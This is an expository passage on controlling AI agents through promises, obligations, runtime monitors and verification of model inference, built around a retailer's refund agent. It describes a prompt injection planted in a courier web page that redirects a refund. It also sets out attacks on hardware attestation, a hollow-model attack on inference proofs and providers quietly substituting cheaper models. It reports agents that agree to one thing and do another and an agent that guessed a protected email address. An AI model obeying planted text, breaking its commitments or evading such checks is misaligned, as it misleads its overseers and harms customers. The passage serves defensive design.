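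AI models sometimes leave approved actions unfinished, but the study found larger losses in the software around them. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, pauses a task while a person decides whether to approve an action. With some arrangements of parallel steps, the tested version recorded the approval but never returned to the approved step. It carried out only 336 of 672 approved actions, and none of the 672 rejected ones. After the researchers repaired the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions went through. The tests repeated 42 proposals under many conditions, so they show a reproducible fault but do not mean that CrewAI loses half of all approvals.

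Google's Agent Development Kit had a similar fault. When a user approved two cancellations in one reply, only one took place, in all three tasks and with all three models. Both took place when the user approved them in separate replies. In both frameworks the approval was on record and the model had already proposed the right action, so a better model would not have helped.

Rejections can also fail. The researchers replayed public workflows from n8n, a tool for connecting online services, and could compare the effects of approval and rejection in 59 of them. Four of the 59 carried out the protected action after the user clicked "Reject". Three never checked the answer. The fourth took the correct branch for a rejection but then wrote "Approved" into the record. A retailer can find such errors before release by running each workflow twice, once with each answer, and comparing the effects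 on the payment system.

An approval can also go out of date. In a test with banking tools, a user approved a transfer on the condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then reduced the balance, and the agent framework Agno still executed the transfer in all four approved cases. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives an insurance example. An agent may approve claims below $5,000 without a senior reviewer, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was correct when given but no longer covers the claim. The paper proposes a controller that checks again just before each action, and whenever the facts, the policy or the agent's authority change. For the refund agent, this means checking the condition when the payment service is about to send the money, even if a supervisor approved the refund an hour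 earlier.

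## When to use promises and when to use obligations

The retailer can obligate the refund agent to file a reason within an hour of each refund, or it can record the agent's own promise to do so. The conduct is the same in both cases, and the agent may fail either way. But Bergstra and Burgess think the choice matters, and they advise designers to avoid coordinating parties through obligations wherever promises could work instead.

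### The case for putting promises first

Bergstra and Burgess conclude that "obligations can be inconsistent, but promises cannot". Their main argument is that promises are local. A promise has one source, which has the information and control it needs to resolve conflicts among its own promises. Obligations can come from many sources, so a party with conflicting obligations has to negotiate with everyone who issued them.

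They add that two parties can still make promises that contradict each other, but then at least one has promised something it doesn't fully control, and others should trust that party less. In the refund case, the mismatch between the two limits showed which party had promised too much.

Bergstra and Burgess add that lawmakers cannot know whether anyone has taken an obligation to heart, so they would do better to get a promise. They also argue that computers cannot feel ethical responsibility, so moral duty is a poor explanation of what a machine promises.

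The comparison is uneven, as they admit, because they never define an obligation, a concept they say they "cannot fathom". That is understandable if obligation means moral duty, but Irwin and colleagues had already defined an obligation in access control as an action that a party must perform on given objects within a time window. This definition can apply to programs because it doesn't require the party to feel anything.

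Bergstra and Burgess concede that obligations have a formal status in laws and regulations, while no public body of promises exists, and that logicians have studied obligations for more than fifty years. They also concede that obligations give rise to promises. For example, if the law forbids cruelty to animals, a cat's owner who goes on holiday must get the cat fed, and a friend may promise to do it. In their later paper, they call obligations a fact of life for people and accept that some, such as a court witness's duty to tell the truth, cannot be reduced to promises.

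### Instructions from four sources

An AI agent makes a good test of these arguments because it receives instructions from several directions. Suppose a customer has returned a coffee machine and asks the refund agent for €180:

- The developer has trained the model to ask a person before making an unusual payment.
- The retailer's prompt tells the agent to refund at most €150 and to settle requests without involving staff.
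- The customer wants the full €180 today.
- The courier's web page, which the agent opens to check on the parcel, contains a planted sentence telling it to send the refund to a different card.

If all four are obligations, the agent cannot meet them all, and it cannot bring the four sources together to negotiate. Promise theory instead models what the agent promises to accept. It could accept the limit from the retailer, requests within that limit from the customer, and only the parcel's status from the web page. It could also promise to pass unusual cases to a person, if the retailer drops its instruction to leave staff out. These promises are consistent, and the agent makes all of them itself.

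However, the agent may not have the control that the argument assumes. The model receives the prompt, the customer's message and the web page all as text, and it may follow the planted sentence even though it promised not to. The retailer gets a more reliable result from wrapper code that allows refunds only to the original card, and a reference monitor with a single written policy would do the same. Locality is therefore a good reason to prefer promises to obligations from many uncoordinated issuers, but a weak reason to prefer them to one well-maintained policy.

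A single source can also contradict itself. If a party makes two different promises to the same recipient, Burgess (2005) counts both as broken and leaves it to a person to decide which is right. His definition would miss an agent that promises the customer €180 and the retailer a limit of €150, because the recipients differ. An AI agent can easily make such conflicting promises if it handles each conversation separately.

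The planted sentence exposes another weakness in promise theory, which treats all four instructions as impositions that take effect only once the agent accepts them. This is a sensible default, but it gives the agent no reason to accept the retailer's instruction and reject the web page's. Bergstra and Burgess say that a party judging the strength of an obligation first considers how far the obligation applies to its own situation, rather than whether the issuer was entitled to impose it. That would be dangerous for an agent that reads web pages, because an attacker can write a sentence that fits the order exactly.

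*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) starts with who is entitled to give instructions. It arranges the parties in layers: the user, the deployer, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tools and services at the end. Authority should narrow as it passes down. A web page belongs to the last layer, so it can supply information but has no authority. If the agent follows an instruction planted in the page, it does so with the user's authority. The deployer can also prohibit something the user requests. Promise theory can record what the agent accepts, but the retailer needs a ranking like this one to decide what the agent should accept.

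The advice to obtain a promise works least well for AI agents, because they can readily agree to do one thing and then do another, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in Shin's file-checking experiment. A record of past conduct is better evidence of what an agent will do, and the retailer can build one from fulfilled obligations as easily as from kept promises.

### How close the two approaches are

Burgess criticizes authors who see a contract as an exchange of obligations that the parties "MUST fulfil", which he considers impossible for autonomous parties. The access-control researchers do not assume this. Irwin and colleagues treat users as autonomous and obligations as contracts that the system cannot enforce. Hilty and colleagues likewise rely on the party's own undertaking, or on a law, to make an obligation binding.

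The contract that Irwin and colleagues describe is easy to write as promises. Let $p$ be permission to write to the log and $r$ the filing of a reason within the hour:

$$\text{system} \xrightarrow{\;+p\;} \text{agent} \qquad \text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;-p\;} \text{system} \qquad \text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+r\,|\,p\;} \text{system}$$

The system promises the permission, the agent promises to use it, and the agent promises to file the reason if it has the permission. The agent also has some choice in this model, because several rules can allow the same action with different obligations attached. For example, the retailer could allow a refund on condition that the agent either files a written reason within an hour or briefs the finance staff the same day.

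Unlike promise theory, the model of Irwin and colleagues lets one party's action create a duty for another that had no say in it. For instance, an employee who requests a vacation obliges the human resources department to review the request within a week. The system also keeps a single record of which duties are fulfilled, whereas in promise theory each party makes its own assessment. A single record suits a retailer that has to satisfy an auditor but is less useful between two companies that don't trust each other's logs.

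Burgess calls impositions generally ineffective, but in the same paper he describes policy imposed by humans on machines as "the natural choice", because people introduce machines to help them. He warns that more sophisticated agents may drift from the constraints they were given.

### Where control works

The payment service controls the money, so it can keep its promise not to accept orders above €150 by refusing a €180 order. It does not control the refund agent, which can send the same order again. The promise is consistent with the central rule because it covers only the service's own response. Burgess therefore makes the tools responsible for allowing access.

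A prohibition at a boundary is enforceable because the boundary's owner can carry it out alone. In a centralized system, Irwin and colleagues likewise convert prohibitions into ordinary access rules. They expect separate obligations not to act to be necessary mainly in distributed systems.

A duty to act is different, because refusing an agent's actions can't make it file a refund reason. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives two conditions for enforcement, but whether they are sufficient has to be proved for each kind of monitor. The monitor must be able to observe the relevant behavior, and every violation must become definite after a finite series of events. A duty without a deadline fails the second condition. A deadline doesn't help a monitor that can only block actions, because the monitor can't make the agent file the reason or keep the deadline from passing.

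What a monitor can enforce therefore depends on its power over each action. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) distinguishes four kinds of action, which might look like this for the retailer's wrapper:

| Kind of action | What the monitor can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Cause it or block it | Recording the refund amount in the retailer's log |
| Insertable | Cause it but not block it | Adding an alert to a channel that other programs also use |
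| Suppressible | Block it but not cause it | Passing on a truthful reason from the agent |
| Observable | Only watch it | The passing of the deadline |

Some duties to act are enforceable if the enforcer can perform the action itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which concerns European data-protection law, calls a policy enforceable if an enforcer can keep the system compliant at all times by causing or suppressing the events under its control. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt also describe enforcement mechanisms that prevent and cause actions. If a supplier's database automatically erases each record after 30 days, the supplier is promising its own conduct, and nobody needs to oblige an AI agent to erase the records.

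An experiment by Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, measured what a boundary adds to written instructions. The party responsible for the data sets the most that any agent may do, and a policy for a particular agent can only narrow this. Agents running on four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5, worked on 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work. The results were as follows:

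| | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent made a forbidden change | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Agent fulfilled the task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did useful work without a security failure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Part of the fall in completed tasks was intentional, because the policy was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks, and the scoring counted these as unfulfilled. The policy was meant to leave only five tasks unchanged, so the experiment cannot show how much the boundary would hinder ordinary work. A language model judged whether the agents had fulfilled their tasks, though a second judge found the same pattern. The figures on forbidden changes and exposed data are more reliable because they come from logs. The researchers work at Redpanda Data, which has its own production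 version of the system.

In four of 1,065 trials with the boundary in place, the agent still disclosed a protected email address it had never received, which it had worked out from a person's name and the domain's usual address format. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden field for fragments of addresses and learned from the number of matching rows. The data owner can promise not to hand over an address, but not that the agent will never guess one. It could make guessing harder by limiting searches and rounding the counts, although Millstone and colleagues did not test these measures.

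A boundary also cannot enforce a rule about motives. The payment service can refuse an order above €150, but it cannot refuse only the orders that the agent sends for a bad reason.

### Turning an obligation into promises

Bergstra and Burgess suggest reading an obligation as a promise by its issuer to treat the others as if they had promised to comply. Suppose the refund agent must file a reason by 15:00. Let $m$ mean that the reason is missing at that time, and $s$ that the retailer suspends the agent's credential:

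$$\text{retailer} \xrightarrow{\;+s\,|\,m\;} \text{agent} \qquad\qquad \text{agent} \xrightarrow{\;+r\;} \text{retailer}$$

The agent may accept the duty by making the second promise, or refuse it. The retailer can keep the first promise either way, because it controls the credential and can check the log itself.

In a similar example from Bergstra and Burgess, a client has used two sessions of a paid service and now owes the fee. They replace this debt with the provider's promises to stop asking for the fee once the client pays, to add its costs and a penalty if the client doesn't, and to sell the claim after a further period to someone who will collect the money. They consider it pointless to look for any deeper obligation behind these promises.

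This translation makes the issuer decide what it will actually do. If the retailer has no response to a missing reason, its rule is little more than a request. But the translation loses the idea that failing to fulfill the duty is wrong in itself. A client who pays late and accepts the penalty has simply chosen the more expensive option. An AI agent with a target for closed cases might similarly accept a short suspension so that it can skip the paperwork.

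The translation also makes the record depend on the agent's consent. If the agent refuses the duty and the retailer forgets to suspend the credential, the only broken promise is the retailer's. An obligation system would still mark the filing duty as violated at 15:00. Neither promise mentions the auditors, for whom the retailer wanted the reasons.

### Turning a promise into an obligation

The translation in the other direction works best for a promise with a definite action and deadline. After the retailer lowered its offer, the refund agent promised to refund the full price of purchases up to €150 within 24 hours. If a customer requests a refund at 9:00 on Monday, a policy rule can create this duty:

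$$\text{obl}(\text{refund agent}, \text{refund}, \text{purchase 9020}, [\text{Mon } 9{:}00, \text{Tue } 9{:}00])$$

The retailer's software can now monitor the deadline and check in advance that the agent will have the necessary permissions. But the formula doesn't separately represent the customer to whom the agent made the promise, and it omits the condition that the payment service carries out the order. If the payment service is down until Tuesday afternoon, the record will show a violation by the agent, even if the agent sent the order within minutes.

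The retailer can fix this by obliging the agent only to send the order, which the agent controls, and recording the payment service's promise separately. The rule that each party can promise only its own conduct is therefore useful even to someone who writes only obligations.

Some promises have no equivalent obligation. Bergstra and Burgess give the example of someone who promises that they have already fed the cat. Nobody can oblige a person to have done something yesterday. Similarly, when an AI agent reports that it has sent a refund, the retailer can't make that true by imposing an obligation, so it has to verify the report.

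The translation also hides where the duty came from. Once "refund purchase 9020" is on a list of obligations, it looks the same whether the agent offered the refund or somebody assigned it. The difference matters if the agent wants to withdraw, because a party can withdraw its own promise, with some damage to its reputation, but generally has to be released from an obligation.

### Duties without agreement

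Obligations can bind people who never agreed to them, which seems to conflict with promise theory. Bergstra and Burgess say that imposing an obligation may impair the other party's autonomy, though they add that this depends on the definition of obligation.

The conflict disappears because a duty can exist without causing anyone to comply, and the central rule excludes only the causing. Suppose the law requires a supplier to erase a customer's data. The supplier has this duty even if it never promised to erase anything, and even if it ignores the law. Neither the law nor a fine erases the data, but a regulator can still fine the supplier for breaching its duty.

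Burgess goes further and argues that authority rests on mutual consent, "even under threat of force". This theory of how societies come to accept authority does not follow from the rule that each party can promise only its own conduct. A reader can accept that rule and still believe that the law binds a supplier without its consent.

The same distinction helps when an AI agent does work for which its deployer is legally responsible. If a law gives the retailer 14 days to refund a returned product, the retailer still has to meet that deadline if the agent refuses to issue the refund. Like the cat's owner, the retailer needs promises from others to meet its own duty. It should first record the obligation, with its source and deadline, and then list the promises by the agent, the payment service and its own staff that will together fulfill it. If those promises don't fully cover the obligation,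 the retailer still has to find another way to meet it.

### Choosing between them

The decision table below is for the issuer, the party that wants the rule. The boundary is the point where someone can block or perform the act. A sanction is a consequence that the other party has reason to avoid. Threatening to revoke an AI agent's credential may not change what the agent does next, so the sanction should fall on the organization responsible for the agent.

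| Who owns the boundary? | Is the act observable? | Has the other party agreed? | Is there a sanction? | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | A promise by the issuer to block the act or perform it itself | The retailer's wrapper blocks orders above €150 and records every amount |
| Issuer | No | Not needed | Not needed | A promise by the issuer to withhold permission until it has evidence | The retailer pays only after its warehouse has scanned the returned product |
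| Another party | Yes | Yes | Yes | An accepted obligation with a deadline | The payment service must report refused orders within an hour or lose part of its fee |
| Another party | Yes | Yes | No | A promise, with a fallback by the issuer | The agent promises to file a reason, and an employee steps in if it doesn't |
| Another party | Yes | No | Yes | An obligation, if the issuer has the authority, and a promise to apply the sanction | A regulator orders a supplier to publish its retention periods and announces the fine for failing to do so |
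| Another party | Yes | No | No | A request, on which nothing else should depend | The retailer asks an outside website to remove a planted instruction |
| Another party | No | Yes | Yes or no | A promise to provide evidence or allow audits, with any sanction tied to the result | A supplier agrees to let an auditor look for records it should have erased |
| Another party | No | No | Yes or no | A promise by the issuer to withhold the data or access | The retailer sends no customer data to a service that refuses audits |

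## Verifying who made a promise and what was computed

Suppose the developer promises the retailer that a particular version of its model will answer every request from the refund agent. The retailer sees only the text it sends and receives, and cannot inspect the developer's servers. If the developer switched to a smaller model to save money, the replies might look much the same.

In promise theory, Burgess assumes that no party can see inside another, so a verifier has only what the other party gives out, such as messages, signatures and measurements. Supplying evidence is a further promise, which the verifier has to accept by checking the evidence. Evidence is useful only if it would be hard to produce when the promise is false, so a log entry such as "model version 4 answered" is not enough, because it is trivial to fake.

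### CFEngine's record

CFEngine, the software from which promise theory grew, shows how much parties can achieve by checking themselves. A CFEngine policy is a list of promises about a machine's state, for example that the administrator account owns every program in a certain directory. According to the CFEngine documentation, a program called cf-agent runs on each machine, by default every five minutes, and does the following:

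1. It asks a central server for a newer policy and downloads it if there is one.
2. It checks the syntax of the new policy.
3. It compares the machine's state with each promise and repairs what it can.
4. It logs each promise as kept, repaired or not kept.

The repairs are convergent, which *Introducing CFEngine* expresses in two rules:

$$\text{CFEngine}(\text{any state}) \to \text{desired state} \qquad \text{CFEngine}(\text{desired state}) \to \text{desired state}$$

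Running cf-agent again on a machine that already complies with its policy changes nothing. If the policy server is down, the machine follows the last policy it downloaded. Nobody can push a policy onto a machine, because each machine fetches its own and its administrator can turn fetching off.

The method works on a large scale. CFEngine (2014) described a group of 40,000 servers at LinkedIn, and CFEngine's *Case studies* now put LinkedIn above 100,000. *Introducing CFEngine* mentions installations of around 200,000 machines. These figures come from the vendor and its product handbook, without failure rates or comparisons with other methods. They do show that very large numbers of machines can keep promises locally when ordinary code can check and repair the promised state. They are weaker evidence about cooperation between strangers because, according to the handbook, most users have their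 machines fetch policy from a central authority.

An outsider can learn little from the logs. The handbook describes the auditor as "part of CFEngine itself", and the central database that CFEngine sells to companies collects what the machines report. An intruder who controls a machine could replace cf-agent with a program that reports "kept" every five minutes. The data center's owner can still inspect the machine by other means, but the owner's customers cannot.

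Periodic checks can also miss changes made between them. Someone who alters a file at 10:01 and restores it at 10:04 can escape checks run at 10:00 and 10:05. Burgess applies the sampling theorem from signal processing to argue that an observer must look twice as often as another party can send a signal in order to follow that party's conduct completely.

### Signed identities and credentials

Before the payment service evaluates a promise, it needs to know who made it. A digital signature identifies the signer only as the holder of a particular private key. The sender signs a message with that key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature and check that nobody has changed the message since.

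Two standards from the World Wide Web Consortium build on signatures. A decentralized identifier is a name that its owner controls through keys. A public document lists the current keys, so the owner can replace one without changing the name or asking a central registrar. A verifiable credential is a signed statement by one party about another. The refund agent could use them as follows:

1. The wrapper creates a pair of keys, and the retailer publishes the public key in the document for the agent's identifier.
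2. The retailer signs a credential that reads, in effect, "The holder of this identifier may order refunds of up to €150 per purchase until December 31."
3. The wrapper signs each refund order and attaches the credential.
4. The payment service checks the signature on the order, the retailer's signature on the credential, the expiry date and a list of revoked credentials.

Checking each signature takes a fraction of a millisecond. Most of the effort goes into protecting the keys and keeping the list of revoked credentials current. The payment service has to trust that the retailer checked what it signed and that only the wrapper can use the agent's key.

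Under the central rule, the credential is the retailer's promise. It shows that the retailer authorized the agent, but not how the agent will behave. The identifier stays the same when the developer replaces the model, so a valid signature does not show which model proposed the refund. If an instruction planted in a web page causes the model to produce a wrong order, the wrapper may sign it like any other. The wrapper should at least keep the key out of the text the model reads, so no message can cause the model to reveal it.

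Anyone can create a new identifier for free, so an identifier without a credential from a known issuer provides no evidence of its owner's past conduct. A signature is also weak evidence when the signer is the party under suspicion. Song (2026) makes this point in *FlashProve-Next* about model providers that sign receipts for their own replies. Such a receipt is still useful in a dispute, because the provider cannot easily deny having issued it.

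### Hardware attestation

Attestation adds evidence about the software. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor and its memory that even the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The process has four steps:

1. The processor loads a program into the protected area and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the program.
2. It signs a report containing the hash and its own firmware version, using a key that depends on a secret in the chip.
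3. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from that key to the manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD.
4. The verifier compares the hash with the one it expects.

The promise being tested is "A genuine chip of this type loaded exactly this software." If the retailer publishes the wrapper's code, the payment service can confirm that the running wrapper contains the €150 check. The hash covers only what the chip loaded at launch, so a prompt or model that arrives later is verified only if the launched program checks it too.

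Estimates of how much confidential computing slows GPUs vary. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1 to 3 percent on Nvidia's B200 chips with well-configured software, and 30 to 40 percent with stock software. On the newer B300, Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13 to 27 percent. Both teams trace the loss to encrypted traffic rather than to the calculations, and Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of one gap by changing one scheduling setting. Both teams' main figures come from single runs, and both work for companies in the confidential-computing business.

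#### Attacks on attestation

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat the protection cheaply. As The Hacker News (2025) reported, the attacks Battering RAM and WireTap worked on older DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail followed within weeks on the current DDR5. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe how theirs works:

1. The attacker places a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to record the traffic.
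2. The processor encrypts memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.
3. The attacker builds a dictionary of ciphertexts and uses it to recognize values while the chip signs a report.
4. These values reveal the signing key, with which the attacker can sign a report about any software on any machine.

The equipment cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000. The machines were fully updated and had the manufacturer's trusted status. Chuang and colleagues also passed Nvidia's attestation using a report from a different computer, while running a language-model application without any protection.

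Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, and Intel has indicated that an update cannot repair the memory encryption in existing chips. A verifier therefore has to know who holds the machine, which ordinary attestation does not show. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that a data center's operator sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each of its chips. The verifier checks that the identifier in the attestation report matches the certificate, which adds about 5 milliseconds. This works well if the operator guards its machines, but it does not protect against the operator's own staff. The operator is adding a promise about its own premises to the manufacturer's promise about the chip.

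Restricting physical access to a server does not stop every attack. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP protection. The attacker needs full control of the host and its firmware storage, which a remote management interface can provide. With the secret, the attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version, so a report from such a chip that its firmware is fully updated is no longer good evidence.

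Large models raise another problem because they run on several chips at once. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that the evidence did not cover the software that manages the network between the chips, or its routing tables. A customer who verifies each protected part must still trust the host for the connections between them.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can replace trust in the chip. Inference is the process of running a trained model on an input, and the provider proves a statement of this form:

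$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

Here $y$ is the reply, $x$ the prompt, $W$ the model's weights and $r$ the random seed for choosing words. $F$ is the exact procedure that computes $y$ from $x$, $W$ and $r$. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes $W$, so the provider cannot later substitute other weights without detection. The client checks the proof against the commitment without having the weights or repeating the calculation.

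Such proofs have improved quickly. In May 2026, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) put their practical limit at models of about 1 billion parameters. By November, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, had proved complete replies from Qwen2.5-32B, which has about 32 billion parameters. For a request of 4,096 tokens (small pieces of text), the proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. It filled 134.8 MiB, and checking it took 19 seconds on one processor core. Results depend heavily on the system and the hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a proof for GPT-2 Small, a far smaller model, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads with only 16 tokens.

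Solberg's figures are low enough to make proofs practical for the refund agent. If the payment service accepts 500 orders a day and each needs one request of 4,096 tokens, one graphics processor can prove them all in about 13 hours for $32. The proofs would fill about 66 GiB a day. If every refund needs two calls to the model, these figures double, and one processor would need about 26 hours to prove each day's requests.

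#### The price of exactness

Solberg's proof covers a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, because floating-point results depend on the hardware and the order of operations. The proof describes the reply that the customer received only if the provider serves that version. For Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-number version and the usual version had the same most likely next token at 86.3 percent of positions. The effect on test scores was small for two related models, whose whole-number versions stayed within 1.7 points of their usual versions on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test.

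The proof is also not zero-knowledge, so it reveals some information about the calculation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a secret model's weights. At 500 refunds a day, the system would produce that many in 40 days, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it has proved inference for Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, using about 18.8 MB of proof per request. But by default, each proof checks only one token. FlashProve also accepts a truncated reply as valid. If the model wrote "Refund €120 once the kettle arrives" and the provider delivered only "Refund €120", the proof would not reveal the omission. Solberg's system covers every generated token and the rule for when to stop.

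#### Checking a sample of the work

Song's FlashProve-Next, which shares Anthropic's name for its system but comes from an independent researcher, leaves the provider's normal floating-point software unchanged. The provider records its calculation and proves only randomly chosen parts of it, within a tolerance for rounding. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is wrong and the proof covers $k$ random parts, the chance of catching the provider is

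$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k$$

Song allows for a provider that makes $2^{64}$ attempts, and wants the provider's total chance of success to stay below $2^{-40}$. The chance of escaping detection on a single attempt is $(1-\sigma)^k$, where $\sigma$ is the fraction of the work that is wrong and $k$ is the number of samples, and it must therefore be below $2^{-104}$. This takes 105 samples if half the work is wrong, but 691 if only a tenth is. The system draws three sets of samples, so the stricter setting requires 2,073 in total, about 6.6 times as many as the other.

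At the default setting, the provider can replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check. The check is adequate for detecting a cheap model that writes whole replies, but relying on it for a refund order is dangerous because the amount may take up only one or two tokens. Song acknowledges that the system does not guarantee protection against small changes to the output. The evidence so far is also limited. A full proof took 450 seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

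#### Valid proofs of a hollow model

A commitment fixes which weights the provider uses but does not guarantee their quality. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a provider that declares a large model but fills most of it with zeros or simple patterns. The provider then performs only the computation of a much smaller model inside it, and every proof remains valid.

If the model is public, the client can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the provider's. If the weights are secret, the client can instead test the committed model's quality once and then use the proofs to confirm that later replies came from the same weights, provided that the provider also answered the test questions with proofs.

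### Running the calculation again

Several independent operators can also run the same request and compare results. If they disagree, a referee has to find the error without repeating everything. Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, uses a method called refereed delegation, which works like this for two operators:

1. Each operator divides the calculation into steps and commits to a hash of the state after each one.
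2. The referee compares the hashes at the midpoint. If they match, the first difference lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first half.
3. The referee keeps halving the remaining part until it has found the single step where the operators diverge.
4. The referee performs that step and rejects the operator that got it wrong.

The search takes about $\log_2 N$ rounds for $N$ steps, so a million steps need about 20 rounds. The method tests the promise "This reply is what the agreed program produces from this input." Song notes that it needs at least one honest operator. If all the operators collude on the same false answer, the referee has no disagreement to settle.

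Honest operators must also get identical results, which computers do not guarantee. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. Two graphics processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different results even if both operators are honest. Gensyn handles this with a software library that fixes the order of operations.

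Running every request twice at least doubles the computation needed for inference. Optimistic systems avoid this by accepting a single result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. *Toward Web 4.0* reports a demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter model and notes that the guarantee depends on a challenger being available. If the payment service sends a refund before the period ends, a successful challenge will not bring the money back. If it waits, the wait has to fit within the 24 hours that the agent promised the customer.

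### Compact fingerprints

Fingerprints let a verifier check a computation without reproducing it exactly. In TOPLOC, the operator hashes features of the activations, the intermediate values that the model calculates. A verifier runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks that its values are close enough to the operator's. This is usually much faster than generating the reply, because the verifier can process all the tokens together rather than one at a time.

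The check is statistical, so it supports only the claim that this model, or something very close to it, processed the text. Changes smaller than the tolerance can pass. The check also requires information that the retailer may not have. Song points out that such methods work when the verifier has the weights, the full context and the random seed, and that the client of a secret model never has all three. A retailer can use TOPLOC if it rents computers to run a public model, but not if it buys replies from the developer.

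*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a scheme in which the client needs only a commitment to the model's weights. The provider commits to every intermediate value, then reveals the values along one path through the network and the weights that connect them. For Llama-2-7B, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a complete proof with the older system zkLLM. The response is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, and it exposes some weights. Checking one path does not directly test the rest of the calculation, so the strength of the scheme depends on how the verifier chooses paths and how often it checks.

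### Auditing a provider from outside

If the developer supplies no evidence, the retailer can still send it test questions and look for unexpected results. Song lists several ways a provider could save money unnoticed, including using a smaller model, less precise weights, a shorter context or a smaller reasoning budget. He argues that a client who sees only the output text cannot detect any of these substitutions if the provider makes them in only a small share of requests.

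Suppose the promised model answers 90 percent of the test questions correctly and a cheaper one answers 80 percent. The retailer wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a switch and accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of audits. If the developer uses the cheaper model for every request, the retailer needs about 70 questions. If the developer uses it for only one request in ten, average accuracy falls just to 89 percent, and the retailer needs about 5,700 questions.

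These numbers hold only if the developer cannot recognize an audit. If it can, it may answer the test questions with the promised model and the customers' requests with the other one. The retailer should therefore take its questions from real refund cases and send them through the same account at ordinary times. Even then, a lower score shows only that something has changed. The cause could be a smaller model or a faulty update, and the retailer may want to complain about either.

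### Proofs about the target system's code

The payment service is in a better position than the developer, because ordinary code enforces its limit. It can try to prove that the code keeps the promise in every possible case. With $A_p$ for the set of refund orders that it has accepted for purchase $p$, the property is:

$$\text{for every purchase } p: \quad \sum_{o \in A_p} \text{amount}(o) \le 150$$

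Every step in a formal proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules, and a small program checks them all. An auditor can therefore rely on that program without trusting whoever wrote the proof. The proof covers every order of events that its assumptions allow, including orders that tests don't try.

Such proofs used to be too expensive for most companies. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that verifying the operating-system kernel seL4 took 20 person-years. It also describes a project in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after repairing bugs. One proof shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, if they run as a single thread,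 meaning one operation at a time.

The conditions in that result matter for payments as well. Suppose two refund orders of €90 for the same purchase arrive together. Two threads both read "refunded so far: €0", find that €90 is below the limit, and accept, so the customer receives €180. A correct proof that assumes a single thread does not rule this out. The payment service has to prove the property for simultaneous orders, or process all orders for one purchase in sequence.

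A proof also applies to a particular piece of code, which may differ from the code on the server. Solberg notes a similar gap in FlashProve, where a proof checker has confirmed the protocol but the programs that carry it out have only been tested. Attestation can narrow the gap for the payment service. The service publishes the proven code, compiles it and gives customers the hash of the result, which they compare with the hash in the chip's report. Customers then no longer have to take the service's word, but they do have to trust the compiler and the hardware.

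The retailer can have the wrapper's €150 check proved in the same way. The model's judgment is different, because nobody has written a formula for when a refund is justified.

### The evidence for one refund

Consider the €120 refund for the broken kettle again, with every kind of evidence in place. If $r$ is the refund order and $e$ the evidence, the payment service can make its acceptance conditional:

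$$\text{payment service} \xrightarrow{\;-r\,|\,e\;} \text{agent}$$

The signature shows that the holder of the agent's key sent the order, and the credential shows that the retailer authorized refunds of this size. The attestation report shows that the wrapper includes the limit. The proof of inference shows that the promised model, given the customer's message and the purchase record, replied with a refund of €120. If the kettle works and the customer lied, all this evidence remains valid because the false message was part of the input, and someone would have to inspect the kettle to discover the lie. Song explicitly says that his system does not guarantee the truth of information from outside tools.

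The evidence doesn't show what the agent will do tomorrow, either. A proof of inference covers a finished calculation, and an attestation report covers software that a chip has already loaded. By tomorrow the developer may have withdrawn the model, or the retailer may have changed the prompt. If the payment service requires fresh evidence with every order, it can refuse orders from an altered wrapper or a different model. That protects the retailer's money, but it doesn't help a customer waiting for a promised refund.

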